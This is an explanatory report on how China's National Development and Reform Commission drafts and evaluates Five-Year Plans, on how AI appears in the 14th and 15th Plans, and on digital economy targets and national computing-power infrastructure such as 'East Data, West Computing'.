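# China's National Development and Reform Commission and AI in the Five-Year Plans

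## What the NDRC does when it drafts a Five-Year Plan

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a ministry under China's cabinet, the State Council, drafts the country's Five-Year Plans, which set the state's economic and social goals. China has completed fourteen plans since 1953, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. The 14th Plan (2021–2025) included artificial intelligence (AI) as one research field among several, and the 15th made it a programme for the whole economy. How far the NDRC was responsible for that change depends on what drafting involves in a system where the Communist Party decides the direction of policy, ministries write the texts and a legislature approves them.

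Planning is only part of the commission's work. According to the US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020), a guide to the ministry's departments, the commission grew out of the former State Development Planning Commission and in March 2003 absorbed many of another economic ministry's approval powers. The commission still holds powers over industrial policy, some prices and large investments. Its Department of Fixed-Asset Investment manages the central government's construction fund and approves major construction projects. Zhang's *NDRC approves key plans to execute national strategies, enhance safety capacity* (2025) reported that the commission had approved an early batch of major projects for 2026, along with a central budget investment plan of about 295 billion yuan ($41 billion).

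For AI, two departments and one subordinate bureau matter most. The Department of Development Strategy and Planning formulates national development strategies. The Department of Innovation and High-Technology Development drafts policy for high-tech industry, and in 2020 it also coordinated work on the digital economy. The digital economy work has since moved to the National Data Administration, which the government inaugurated in October 2023. Lin's *解码国家数据局* ("Decoding the National Data Administration") lists the duties the new bureau took over from the NDRC: coordinating the digital economy, carrying out the national big data strategy, building the basic rules for data as an economic resource, and planning the layout of digital infrastructure. The list does not include high-tech industry policy, which appears to have stayed with the Department of Innovation and High-Technology Development.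 According to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*, the bureau has vice-ministerial rank and the NDRC manages it, so the duties that moved remain under the NDRC.

### From preliminary research to final evaluation

On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passed the National Development Planning Law, which took effect the same day. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) presents the adopted text alongside three earlier drafts. Much of the law codifies what officials already did, which Zheng Shanjie, the NDRC's chairman, gave as the aim when he presented the first draft in April 2025. The legislature's gazette carries his speech alongside *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (Li, 2026), the official explanation of the final draft. Officials therefore drafted the 14th Plan according to earlier practice, not the law. Strictly speaking, the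 same is true of the 15th, which the NPC approved on the day it passed the law. Officials did have some written guidance before then. *《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法》解读* (Fujian Department of Finance, 2026), an explainer for provincial finance officials, cites a 2018 document in which the Party and the State Council laid down how the various plans relate to one another.

The law does not name the NDRC. Article 7 assigns the drafting to the State Council's "department in charge" of national development plans, and two other texts show that this department is the NDRC. The commission's own statement of functions, which StratML reproduces, includes formulating medium- and long-term plans and leading a unified planning mechanism. Article 36 of the law has provinces send their draft plans to the department in charge, while the corresponding passage of the 15th Plan has them send the plans to the State Council's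 "development and reform authorities". That wording is from EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform.

Officials begin with preliminary research, studying long-range problems and proposing a basic approach to the plan (Article 10). The Party's Central Committee then issues its Recommendations, which set the plan's direction. The State Council organises the drafting on that basis, and the NDRC writes the text with other ministries. The result is the Outline, which despite its name is the complete plan. The drafters must weigh fiscal capacity and major risks, compare alternative schemes, consult the public and have experts assess the main questions. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that a month of online consultation on the 15th Plan drew more than 3.11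 million responses, but not how many of them changed the text.

Under Article 15, the NDRC submits the finished draft, with the experts' reports, to the Party centre and the State Council. Later, before the NPC's annual session, it briefs the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee on the drafting and on a preliminary version of the plan. The committee conducts a preliminary examination and returns its opinions (Article 18), but the law does not require the NDRC to adopt or answer them. At the session, the delegations review the draft, the committee reports on it and the full NPC votes. The 15th Plan passed with 2,758 votes in favour, one against and two abstentions, according to the count Changhao (2026) compiled for the newsletter *NPC Observer Monthly*.

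After the vote, the plan can be changed only if the State Council proposes an adjustment, the Party centre agrees to it, and the NPC's Standing Committee, the smaller body that meets between sessions, approves it (Article 21). The NDRC drafts "implementation opinions" with other ministries, and once these are approved, each region and ministry works out its own measures (Article 22). The NDRC also monitors progress (Article 28). Halfway through the period, the State Council submits a mid-term evaluation to the Standing Committee, and before the period ends, it submits a final evaluation to the full NPC along with the draft of the next plan. The NDRC and the ministries it works with carry out both evaluations (Article 32).

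### Four documents and two sorts of target

News reports often call both the Recommendations and the Outline "the Five-Year Plan" because they have the same number and appear within months of each other. Two further documents add detail to the Outline, one by field and the other by year.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Party Central Committee | Party Central Committee | Direction of the coming plan |
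| Outline | NDRC with other ministries | NPC | Full plan, with indicators and major projects |
| Special plan | The bodies responsible for the field | Varies; often the State Council | Detailed tasks for one field |
| Annual plan | NDRC with other ministries | NPC | One year's share of the Outline's targets |

The digital economy plan for 2021–2025, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划*, is a special plan and cites the 14th Outline as its basis in the opening paragraph. The NPC considers an annual plan every March. It passed the 2026 plan on the same day as the 15th Outline, with three votes against and eleven abstentions, slightly more dissent than the Outline received.

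The Outline's numerical targets are either binding or anticipatory, which EUCLERA also translates as "indicative". Governments are accountable for meeting binding indicators, while anticipatory ones describe what the government expects and encourages. Of the 20 indicators in the 15th Plan, eight are binding and twelve anticipatory. The 17% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP over five years is binding. The planned rise in the share of GDP from core digital industries (those that make digital products and services), from 10.5% to 12.5%, is anticipatory. Under the plan's last chapter, the government divides each binding target into parts and assigns them to responsible bodies, but for anticipatory targets it commits only to creating favourable policies and a favourable legal environment. All the binding targets fall under wellbeing, the environment or security. AI has no indicator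 of its own, and no official is required to meet the closest one, the digital industries' share of GDP.

### Whether the NDRC sets China's AI priorities

The common description of the NDRC as the body that sets China's AI priorities rests on several premises, some sounder than others.

The NDRC writes the Outline with other ministries, but that does not mean it chooses the plan's direction. The Recommendations come first, the Party centre reviews the draft before the legislature sees it, and any later adjustment also needs the Party's consent. Article 8 requires the Outline to contain indicators, major policy measures and major projects. Within the limits set by the Party, the drafters have considerable influence over which of many possible ones express its general instructions.

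The claim also assumes that the rest of the government follows the Outline, and on paper the NDRC is in a strong position to ensure this. Article 24 requires ministries to base national special plans on the Outline and keep them consistent with its objectives, direction, policy measures and major projects. The 15th Plan also requires the NDRC to align a plan with the Outline before it goes to the Party centre or the State Council for approval. Provinces send their draft plans to the NDRC for the same purpose, and file them again after their own congresses have approved them (Article 36). Central funds also go first to the tasks and projects in the Outline (Article 27), and the NDRC approves many of the projects.

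*Two Sessions* (2026), an analysis by the research firm China Policy, interprets the whole law as a transfer of planning power from ministries and localities to the centre. It also finds that planning and budgeting remain weakly linked, and that officials are still working out how to settle conflicts between departments. The need for alignment is a sign of how loosely the system has worked. The Fujian Department of Finance concedes that lower-level plans have been too numerous, often poor in quality and prone to overlap. A ministry that must align so many plans can probably catch open contradictions, but it is less likely to control each plan's priorities.

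China may not set its AI priorities in the Five-Year Plans at all. The State Council issued the national AI development plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), in July 2017, in the middle of a planning period. It also sent ministries and provinces the AI+ initiative, a programme to apply AI across the economy, in 2025, before the 15th Outline existed. The NDRC may have helped draft some of these State Council documents. Party bodies issue plans too. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued the informatisation plan for 2021–2025, according to the contents list of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *科技创新战略通用文件* (2022), a collection of technology policy documents.

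The NDRC turns priorities into a plan and then holds other bodies to it. This gives it less power than setting the priorities would, but its role is more than clerical.

### A drafter that evaluates its own plan

The NDRC writes the plan, monitors it and prepares both evaluations, and nothing in Articles 28 to 32 requires an outside evaluator. This gives the commission an incentive to judge the plan generously, and its assessments so far have been favorable. In its report on the annual plans for 2025 and 2026, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), the NDRC told the NPC that the country had met the year's main goals and brought the 14th Plan to a successful close. The 15th Outline, which the NDRC also drafted, opens with much the same assessment. That assessment may be correct, but a reader has little means of telling whether it is accurate or too generous.

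The NDRC also helped write the rules for this arrangement. It prepared the first draft of the planning law with the Ministry of Justice, and that draft covered approval and supervision by the legislature in a few general clauses. Members of the Standing Committee objected, and the second draft gave approval and supervision a chapter each.

The rules on publishing the mid-term evaluation changed in a similar way. The first draft contained no duty to publish it. The drafts of September and December 2025 required the evaluation report, the Standing Committee's opinions on it and the State Council's response to be sent to NPC delegates and released to the public. The adopted Article 30 keeps the duty but qualifies it, saying that the government is to publish the material "in an appropriate manner" and to "accept public supervision".

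Observers and legislators have described the law in opposite terms. The research firm Trivium China titled its piece *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026). The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee presented the new wording of Article 30 as a response to delegates who wanted stronger public supervision. Its report, which the gazette carries with Li's speech, did not explain the qualifier. The critics have the better case when the adopted wording is compared with the December draft. Officials may now choose the form of publication, and a short summary might be enough. The law also sets no procedure for "public supervision". The adopted law is still more open than the NDRC's own first draft.

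Defenders of the arrangement can answer that other bodies check the NDRC's work. The NPC and its Standing Committee supervise implementation, and the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee handles the day-to-day supervision (Article 29). Before the Standing Committee considers a mid-term evaluation, the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee must make its own inquiries and report on them. Afterwards, the State Council must state in writing what it did with the Standing Committee's opinions. No one has to give the legislature such an account at the drafting stage. Auditors and state anti-corruption investigators also supervise implementation within their existing remits (Article 33), and officials who abuse their position in planning work are liable under the law (Article 35).

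These checks are limited. The Party centre must consent to both evaluations before legislators receive them. Delegates may in principle reject a plan, but in practice they do not. The most contested item on Changhao's list for the 2026 session, the report of the Supreme People's Court, passed with 2,703 votes in favour and 44 against. The National Audit Office is itself part of the State Council, and auditors are better placed to find misspent money than to judge whether a ministry chose the right goals. Outsiders can at least compare the published figure for carbon intensity with a binding target, but AI has no indicator of its own in the plan's main table, so assessments of its progress depend more on the NDRC's own account.

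## AI as a frontier field in the 14th Plan

The NPC approved the 14th Outline in March 2021. None of its 20 indicators is for AI. The text mentions AI most prominently in Chapter 4, on the state's scientific strength, where the official Chinese version, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*, lists it among the 前沿领域, or frontier fields. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the term as "cutting-edge fields" in its *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021).

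The chapter uses "frontier field" to mean an area of science and technology that affects national security and overall development, and in which the state commits to running major, forward-looking research projects. It separately lists subjects chosen for the country's "pressing and long-term needs", such as infectious disease control, medical equipment, basic materials, and oil and gas exploration. The main text gives eight examples of frontier fields, and a box below it, which CSET also translates, groups them into seven.

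| Frontier field | Examples of what the entry asks for |
|---|---|
| New-generation AI | Basic theory, dedicated chips, open-source deep learning frameworks |
| Quantum information | Quantum communication, a prototype general quantum computer |
| Integrated circuits (semiconductors) | Design tools, key equipment and materials, advanced memory |
| Brain science and brain-inspired research | A map of the brain's neural connections, brain-computer links |
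| Genetics and biotechnology | Synthetic biology, new vaccines, new crop and livestock varieties |
| Clinical medicine and health | Research on the causes of cancer and heart disease, regenerative medicine |
| Deep space, deep earth, deep sea and polar exploration | Mars and asteroid missions, reusable launch systems, heavy icebreakers |

The AI entry is two sentences long. The first calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, the development of dedicated chips, and the construction of open-source algorithm platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train neural networks. The second calls for innovation in four areas: learning, inference and decision-making; images and graphics; voice and video; and natural language recognition and processing.

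The AI entry has no number, date or named machine, which makes it harder to check than some of the others. The entry on exploration commits the state to completing the fourth phase of its lunar programme, and another calls for a quantum computing prototype. AI comes first in the box, but nothing in the plan indicates that the order is a ranking, and AI comes fourth in the list of fields for new national laboratories.

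### A research field and a digital industry

AI appears again in Chapter 15, on the digital economy, as one of seven "key industries". The others are cloud computing, big data, the internet of things, the industrial internet, blockchain, and virtual and augmented reality. This list is easy to confuse with the list of frontier fields because both have seven items and include AI.

Chapter 15 calls for building datasets for important industries, designing and manufacturing products such as smart medical equipment, delivery vehicles and recognition systems, and creating an open platform to bring AI into wider commercial use. These tasks serve the digital industry's need for products and customers, whereas frontier research should yield theories, chips and software tools. The plan also has a target for the digital industries' share of GDP, which sales of AI products can raise but a new theory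 of machine learning cannot until someone sells a product based on it.

The plan does not divide AI cleanly between chapters. Chapter 15 also calls for research breakthroughs in "key AI algorithms", alongside high-end chips, operating systems and sensors, and Chapter 9 includes brain-inspired intelligence among the industries of the future. It is therefore better to classify AI tasks by their nature than by chapter.

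### Laboratories, projects and money

Under Chapter 4, the state would support the frontier fields mainly by setting up national laboratories in AI and five other areas and by running major national science and technology projects. The plan also called for spending on research and development (R&D) to grow by more than 7% a year and for basic research to rise to over 8% of that spending, but it reserved no share of either for AI. Chapter 7 added methods for running projects, including open calls to solve a published problem and "horse racing", in which several teams work on the same problem at once.

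The Ministry of Science and Technology, not the NDRC, managed the major project for AI, "New Generation AI". It was one of a group of projects with a horizon of 2030 and began before the 14th Plan. The ministry published calls listing research tasks that teams could apply for. The 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered about 560 million yuan of state money for 22 tasks. Most tasks would support one or two projects of three to five years, each with no more than ten participating organisations.

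A year later the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) offered 534 million yuan (about $82 million at the time) for 21 tasks. Except in basic theory, applicants had to match each yuan of state money with at least two from other sources, or four for two of the agricultural tasks.

These two calls are some of the more direct evidence of the listing's effect, and they suggest that it changed little at first. Both cite the 2017 national AI development plan as their basis. The ministry repeated the project's overall objective word for word and offered about 5% less state money. However, the calls cover only one funding channel, and officials may have settled the 2021 budget before the Outline could influence it.

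The government published a special plan for science and technology innovation in the 13th Plan period, but CSET (2022) had not seen a comparable document for 2021–2025 by 11 October 2022. Such a plan might have connected the two-sentence entry in the Outline to the detailed tasks in the ministry's call for research proposals. Without one, outsiders had little information about how the two were linked.

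The NDRC's role was closer to construction and investment. In its account of 2025, it describes support for national laboratories in Suzhou and Lingang, whose tasks include building a materials research facility and a test facility for brain-computer interfaces. The support came under a programme to which the government had allocated 800 billion yuan from ultra-long treasury bonds, most of it for purposes unrelated to frontier science. The Outline's box of major scientific installations lists facilities such as light sources, wind tunnels and observatories, but none specifically for AI. The Outline covers computing centres elsewhere, as infrastructure for the digital economy.

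### Chip controls and generative AI

About a year and a half after the plan was adopted, two events changed the conditions for AI research in China. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. At the end of November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, became the field's main focus.

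The entry's treatment of chips holds up fairly well. The drafters asked for dedicated AI chips, and the neighbouring entry on integrated circuits covers key manufacturing equipment. The need for both was easy to foresee, since the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. But the drafters treated AI chips as a subject for research. The entry does not cover how many chips Chinese developers would need, or how they would get them if imports stopped.

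The entry is weaker on models. It lists deep learning frameworks and natural language processing, both essential to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. But it puts natural language last among the areas for innovation and does not mention large models, generating text or images, or the computing power that training requires. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, so the NDRC had some evidence available when it was drafting. The drafters may have missed its importance or thought it too specific for a two-sentence entry.

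Drafts of the science ministry's calls for proposals show more clearly what officials expected researchers to pursue. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议* listed neural networks modelled on the structure of the brain first, followed by spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. One stated reason was that existing networks needed too many labelled examples, and the draft called for methods that would cut the number by an order of magnitude. Developers of large language models got around much of this problem differently, by training on huge quantities of unlabelled text.

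By 2022 the emphasis had begun to shift. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), a draft that predates both ChatGPT and the October controls, opens with theory for "more general" AI and new kinds of computing chips. The Outline's brief wording let the ministry redirect research without an amendment to the plan, but it also means that almost any result in AI can count as fulfilling the entry.

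### What the official evaluations acknowledge

The NDRC's Zheng Shanjie presented the mid-term evaluation to the NPC's Standing Committee in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. According to Xinhua's *China works to meet 14th Five-Year Plan targets* (2023), Zheng said implementation had laid a solid foundation and listed remaining challenges, including weak long-term support for consumption. The South China Morning Post reported that goals for energy consumption, carbon emissions, air quality and childcare were lagging.

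Unlike AI, each of those four subjects has a numerical indicator in the Outline. It is unclear from the press coverage whether the full evaluation discussed the AI entry.

Other official documents did recognise the change in the technology. *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), a yearly report on digital development, counts AI chips and general-purpose large models among the results of 2023. *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024) describes a "war of a hundred models" among developers that was giving way to a wide range of applications. Neither report evaluates the Five-Year Plan. In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang still grouped AI with quantum technology as a frontier field in the government's annual work report.

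The NDRC declared the 14th Plan a success in its annual report of March 2026, its closing account of the period. The English version, *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), states that the government achieved the targets of all 102 major projects in the plan. Its passage on AI covers open-source models, datasets, AI agents and robots. Daily use of large models had grown 30-fold during 2025, and they had more than 600 million users. The NDRC presents these results as progress but does not compare them with what the drafters had asked for in 2021.

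China's results against the plan's general research targets were mixed. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Sci-tech Leap During 14th FYP Period* (2025) reported that China had met all three of the plan's innovation indicators ahead of schedule. High-value patents, for example, had reached 14 per 10,000 people against a target of 12. But China missed the goal of raising basic research to 8% of R&D spending, which appeared in the text of Chapter 4 but not in the table of indicators. Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026) cites the science minister's figure of 7.08% for 2025 and presents it as the first time the share had passed 7%. At that year's level of R&D spending, reaching 8% would have taken roughly another 36 billion yuan. The shortfall matters for AI because the plan's AI entry lists basic theory first, although the figure does not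 show how much of the shortfall was in AI.

### Whether China leads the world in AI

The strongest official claim about results is in the same NDRC report, whose English version says that China "now leads the world" in research and application in AI, biomedicine, robotics and quantum technology. The Chinese phrase, 走在世界前列 ("in the world's front ranks"), is weaker. Premier Li Qiang used the same phrase in the work report he delivered that day, so the whole government shared the assessment. On open-source models, which developers release for others to run and modify, the Chinese wording, 全球领先 ("globally leading"), is nearly as strong as the English.

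At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with openly released weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. The claim about open models is therefore correct, as is the Chinese wording about the front ranks. The English wording is wrong if it refers to the most capable models. It is harder to judge if it refers to application, because growth in Chinese use and the number of Chinese users don't show how China compares with other countries.

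Even the weaker claim implies considerable change since the plan began. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had thought of themselves as "still doing the catching up". The science ministry's AI project similarly aimed first to match the leading countries and then to lead.

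It is much harder to show that the listing helped cause this. An economist would normally compare the funding, patents or output of industries named in a plan with those of similar industries left out, before and after the plan's approval. This method suits AI poorly because the State Council had already singled it out in 2017, so 2021 is not a clean starting point, and because governments tend to name fields that they expect to grow anyway. AI investment also rose worldwide after ChatGPT, including in countries without Five-Year Plans. Once the state favours AI, researchers and companies have a reason to describe existing work as AI, which can raise the count of AI patents without any new research. An average effect across all the industries a plan names would not show the effect on AI in particular. The 14th Outline also named AI both as a research field and as an industry, so even a clear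 jump after 2021 could not be credited to the frontier listing alone.

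## Digital economy targets and computing power as infrastructure

The 14th Outline supported AI research through laboratories and grants, but it planned computing power, the capacity of servers to carry out calculations, as infrastructure. Its Chapter 11 calls for a national system of data centres with several hubs, coordinated scheduling of computing power, and new supercomputing centres. The State Council gave the details in the 14th Five-Year Plan for Digital Economy Development, published on 12 January 2022. China Daily's *Highlights of the blueprint for China's digital economy in 2021-2025* (2022) and UNEP's *14th Five Year Plan for the Development of Digital Economy*, an entry in a United Nations database of laws and policies, both describe it as the first national special plan on the digital economy. The UNEP entry counts eight main tasks and eleven projects.

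The digital economy plan does not name its drafters. The NDRC probably led the drafting, since it coordinated digital economy policy at the time, but the evidence is indirect and clearly shows only that the NDRC was in charge of carrying out the plan. Huang Xin reported shortly after the plan's release that an unnamed NDRC official had explained its design to the press. The plan lists the NDRC first among the three bodies responsible for supervising and evaluating it, ahead of the central cyberspace office and the industry ministry. In July 2022 the State Council also approved a standing conference of 20 departments on the digital economy, headed by the NDRC, according to the State Council's *Inter-ministerial system established for development of digital economy* (2022).

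Two other plans for 2021–2025 have similar names. The Party's informatisation plan covers the use of information technology in government and society as well as the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry* (2021) came out on 30 November and covers only the industry that collects, stores, processes and analyses data. The ministry expected this industry to grow by about 25% a year, from roughly 1 trillion yuan in 2020 to more than 3 trillion in 2025.

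The digital economy plan has eight numerical targets, none of which measures computing power or AI. The main target was to raise core digital industries from 7.8% of GDP in 2020 to 10% in 2025. Gigabit broadband users were to increase from 6.4 million to 60 million (Xu, 2022, *Targets set for growth of digital sector*), and users of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, from 460 million to 800 million. The China Project's *Smart trash cans but no social media* lists the other five, which cover software revenue, industrial internet platforms, online retail, total e-commerce and online government services.

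At least one of these targets was very easy to meet. The NDRC reported in March 2026 that 238 million users had gigabit access, about four times the 2025 target.

The plan covers AI more in its text than in its targets. It lists AI among the fields for basic research and among the industries whose supply chains need strengthening. It also calls for the "orderly" development of AI computing centres, which would combine computing power, general-purpose algorithms and development tools in one facility. These centres are meant to support public services, smart cities, factories, self-driving vehicles and language technology, among other uses. The drafters thus expected AI developers to need shared facilities but did not estimate how large these would have to be.

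### The digital industries' share of GDP

The plan's main target measures the digital economy's value added as a share of all GDP, and it leaves out traditional industries. Value added is what an industry earns from its sales minus what it pays other businesses for inputs. When the 14th Outline first published the target in March 2021, *Digital economy to account for 10% of fresh output in nation* (He, 2021) wrongly described it as a share of newly added output and equated the digital economy with improving traditional industries through digital tools.

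CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) uses a much broader measure, which includes the output that CAICT, a state research institute for information technology, attributes to digital technology in other industries. It puts the whole digital economy at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8% of GDP. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts core digital industries alone at 14.1 trillion yuan, or 10.5% of GDP.

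China therefore passed the 10% target a year early, and the 15th Outline set a new one of 12.5% for 2030. The two targets can be compared by how much faster than nominal GDP (GDP before adjusting for inflation) the digital industries must grow to meet them. For the first target, 10 divided by 7.8 is 1.282, and the fifth root of 1.282 is 1.051, so the industries had to outgrow GDP by about 5.1% a year.

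| Period | Share at start | Share at end | Years | Growth relative to GDP, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14th Plan target, 2020–2025 | 7.8% | 10% | 5 | 5.1% |
| Actual result, 2020–2024 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 4 | 7.7% |
| 15th Plan target, from the 2024 share | 10.5% | 12.5% | 6 | 2.9% |

By CAICT's figures, nominal GDP grew by about 4.2% in 2024. At that rate, the old target would have required the digital industries to grow by 9.5% a year, while the new one, though a higher share of GDP, requires 7.3%. The new target would be somewhat harder to meet if the share did not rise in 2025, which is possible because the NDRC gives that year's share only as "over 10.5%". The share would then have to grow by about 3.5% a year to go from 10.5% to 12.5% in the remaining five years, still well below the pace of the 14th Plan.

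Statistical revisions complicate the comparison. In April 2025 the official figure for the 2024 share was still about 10%, according to Huanqiu's *“数字中国”10周年！中国数字经济加速跑* (2025), and the bureau published 10.5% only at the end of December. Measured from 10%, the 2030 target would require 3.8% a year instead of 2.9%. The 5.1% for the earlier target is more reliable because it uses the same numbers the drafters used. The actual result of 7.7% is the least certain because it combines a 2020 share published by early 2022 with a 2024 share published almost four years later. If statisticians raised the 2020 share to 8.2%, for example, the result would fall to 6.4%, still above what the plan required.

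The digital industries' share of GDP is a poor measure of AI, whichever figures one uses. Of the 2024 total, 44% came from applying digital technology, which includes software and telecommunications, and 34% from manufacturing digital products such as computers and phones. AI companies' sales are spread across these categories, and a good year for phone makers can raise the share without any progress in AI. Successful use of AI can even lower the share. If a steelmaker uses AI to cut its energy bill, the gain counts as value added in steel, so GDP grows while the digital industries do not. A model that a developer gives away adds almost nothing directly to the share.

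### Planning computing power like electricity

The Chinese government set out to organise data centres similarly to a power grid, in which planners often put power stations where fuel, wind or sunlight is plentiful, long lines carry the electricity to cities, and a dispatcher matches supply with demand. The digital economy plan names eight computing hubs, regions where the central government chose to concentrate large data centres serving the whole country: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, data centres are to be grouped into ten clusters, according to the National Development and Reform Commission's *Promoting the Healthy Development of the Digital Economy in China* (2022).

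In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), the project that connects the hubs. Most of China's large cities and internet companies are in the east, but land and renewable power are easier to find in the west. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, for example, data centres get more than 86% of their electricity from green sources and pay the lowest power costs in the country, according to an article by Zheng Xingyu and Mou Wenbo on the city's computing industry. Moving data centres west also brings investment to poorer regions and eases the load on eastern power grids.

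Distance limits which computing tasks can move to remote data centres. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,500 kilometres away adds at least 15 milliseconds to a request and its reply, before any delay from network equipment. That delay hardly matters for storing archives or training an AI model, but it can matter for controlling a factory robot or a vehicle. For such uses, the plan calls for more edge computing, which processes data close to the people or machines that need the result.

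The comparison with electricity is also weak because computing power is less interchangeable. A program written for one company's AI chips may need a good deal of rewriting to run on another's. The chips in a large training run also exchange data constantly, so they work best side by side. A national network can send a whole job to a distant data centre with free capacity, but it cannot easily combine scattered servers into one large machine.

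Computing capacity, usually measured in EFLOPS, or quintillions (10¹⁸) of calculations per second, has grown quickly. *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023) gives more than 180 EFLOPS for the end of 2022, and Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, gave more than 230 for the end of 2023. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 280, which implies growth of about 25% a year since 2022. China Daily (2025) reported in May 2025 that the official aim was to pass 300 EFLOPS by the end of that year, only 7% above the 2024 figure.

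The number of server racks has more than doubled, from 6.5 million at the end of 2022 to about 13.73 million in the NDRC's latest report.

These totals are only a rough guide to what China can do in AI. The 2024 figure is for calculations with 32-bit numbers, but AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, which the same chip processes faster. At the end of 2024, just over 30% of the computing power was meant for AI, according to Huanqiu, and most was for more general use. The rack count includes all racks in operation, including any that are little used.

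### Data centres without enough customers

Critics argue that much of this capacity was built without regard for who would use it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th Plan, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national performance targets, often without considering the local grid, the supply of renewable power, suitability for AI or actual demand.

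The digital economy plan gave an early warning against low-level duplication and blindly following trends, but addressed it to private investors rather than local officials.

Local governments outside the eight hubs can still justify building their own computing capacity, even though national planners want to concentrate it elsewhere. Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin describe how Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and the electricity it uses. The city has also set up an industrial fund of 2 billion yuan (roughly $280 million), with power and computing infrastructure as priorities. It is in a national pilot scheme for computing with very short delays, so it can plausibly claim to serve nearby users, and its data centres may well find customers. Its claim to "green" computing is weaker, since thermal power stations produced about 88% of the electricity from its larger generators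 in 2025.

There is little evidence on how much capacity is idle. Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own equipment instead of renting from cloud providers, so the figure seems to reflect how far organisations have adopted the cloud, and it does not mean that 72% of Chinese servers are idle. The low rate is still indirect evidence of waste, because an organisation with its own servers must buy enough for its busiest hours, while a cloud provider can share the same machines among many customers.

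Reports from the hubs are consistent with this but don't give a rate. Zheng and Mou are generally enthusiastic about Hohhot, but write that the city still needs to improve its use of computing power and its scheduling with other regions. They also describe a new market there for AI services priced by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, but concede that its trading volume is still unproven.

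CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), however, finds that demand for computing exceeds supply and that the gap is widening. The institute works closely with the government and has some interest in presenting the sector as promising, but the finding is believable given how fast the use of large models grew in 2025. A shortage can coexist with idle capacity if the unused servers are of the wrong type, in the wrong place or hard for outsiders to rent. For example, a developer who needs thousands of advanced AI chips can't use ordinary servers sitting idle in a small city instead.

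Some spare capacity was also deliberate. The industry ministry's big data plan called for building digital infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand, as governments do with roads. The argument for building early is weaker for computing, because a server can be outdated within a few years while a road lasts for decades.

### The reply in the 15th Outline

The 15th Outline (quoted here from EUCLERA's translation) covers computing power in Chapter 12, Section 1, and in a box on new infrastructure. Most of the provisions address the mismatch between supply and demand. The government is to coordinate where data centres go and speed up work on the hub clusters. Other regions may expand "moderately" where users need low latency. New data centres should be located alongside green electricity, and a national platform is to monitor computing power and direct computing tasks to where there is capacity.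 The box also calls for standards on "grid connection" for computing resources, a term taken from electricity.

Other provisions are meant to attract customers. The Outline encourages government bodies to buy computing as a service and supports leasing, so that users need not own servers. It also aims to lower costs for small and medium-sized companies, and the box includes the development of public cloud services. The state also wants market investors to pay for more of the construction. The NDRC reports that the first investment trusts holding computing facilities were listed in 2025, which lets private investors buy a share of the income from existing data centres.

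Schaefer reads these measures as a response to American export controls on advanced chips. China cannot buy all the chips it wants, and she thinks the state can do little more to speed up development of its own, but it can get more work out of the hardware it already has. The Outline's call for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software supports her reading. The attention to public cloud does too, since large providers can make better use of scarce chips than many small data centres can.

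Chip controls cannot fully explain the policy, though. The 14th Outline called for coordinated scheduling of computing power in March 2021, and the digital economy plan repeated the call in January 2022, nine months before the October 2022 controls. At that stage, saving energy and developing western China were sufficient reasons for the policy. The controls probably made it more urgent and shifted its purpose towards AI.

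Under the Outline, the government will also study whether to build "ultra-large" clusters for AI computing. This differs from using old servers better because such a cluster would need a large number of advanced chips in one place, which the export controls restrict. That may be why the government has committed only to a feasibility study.

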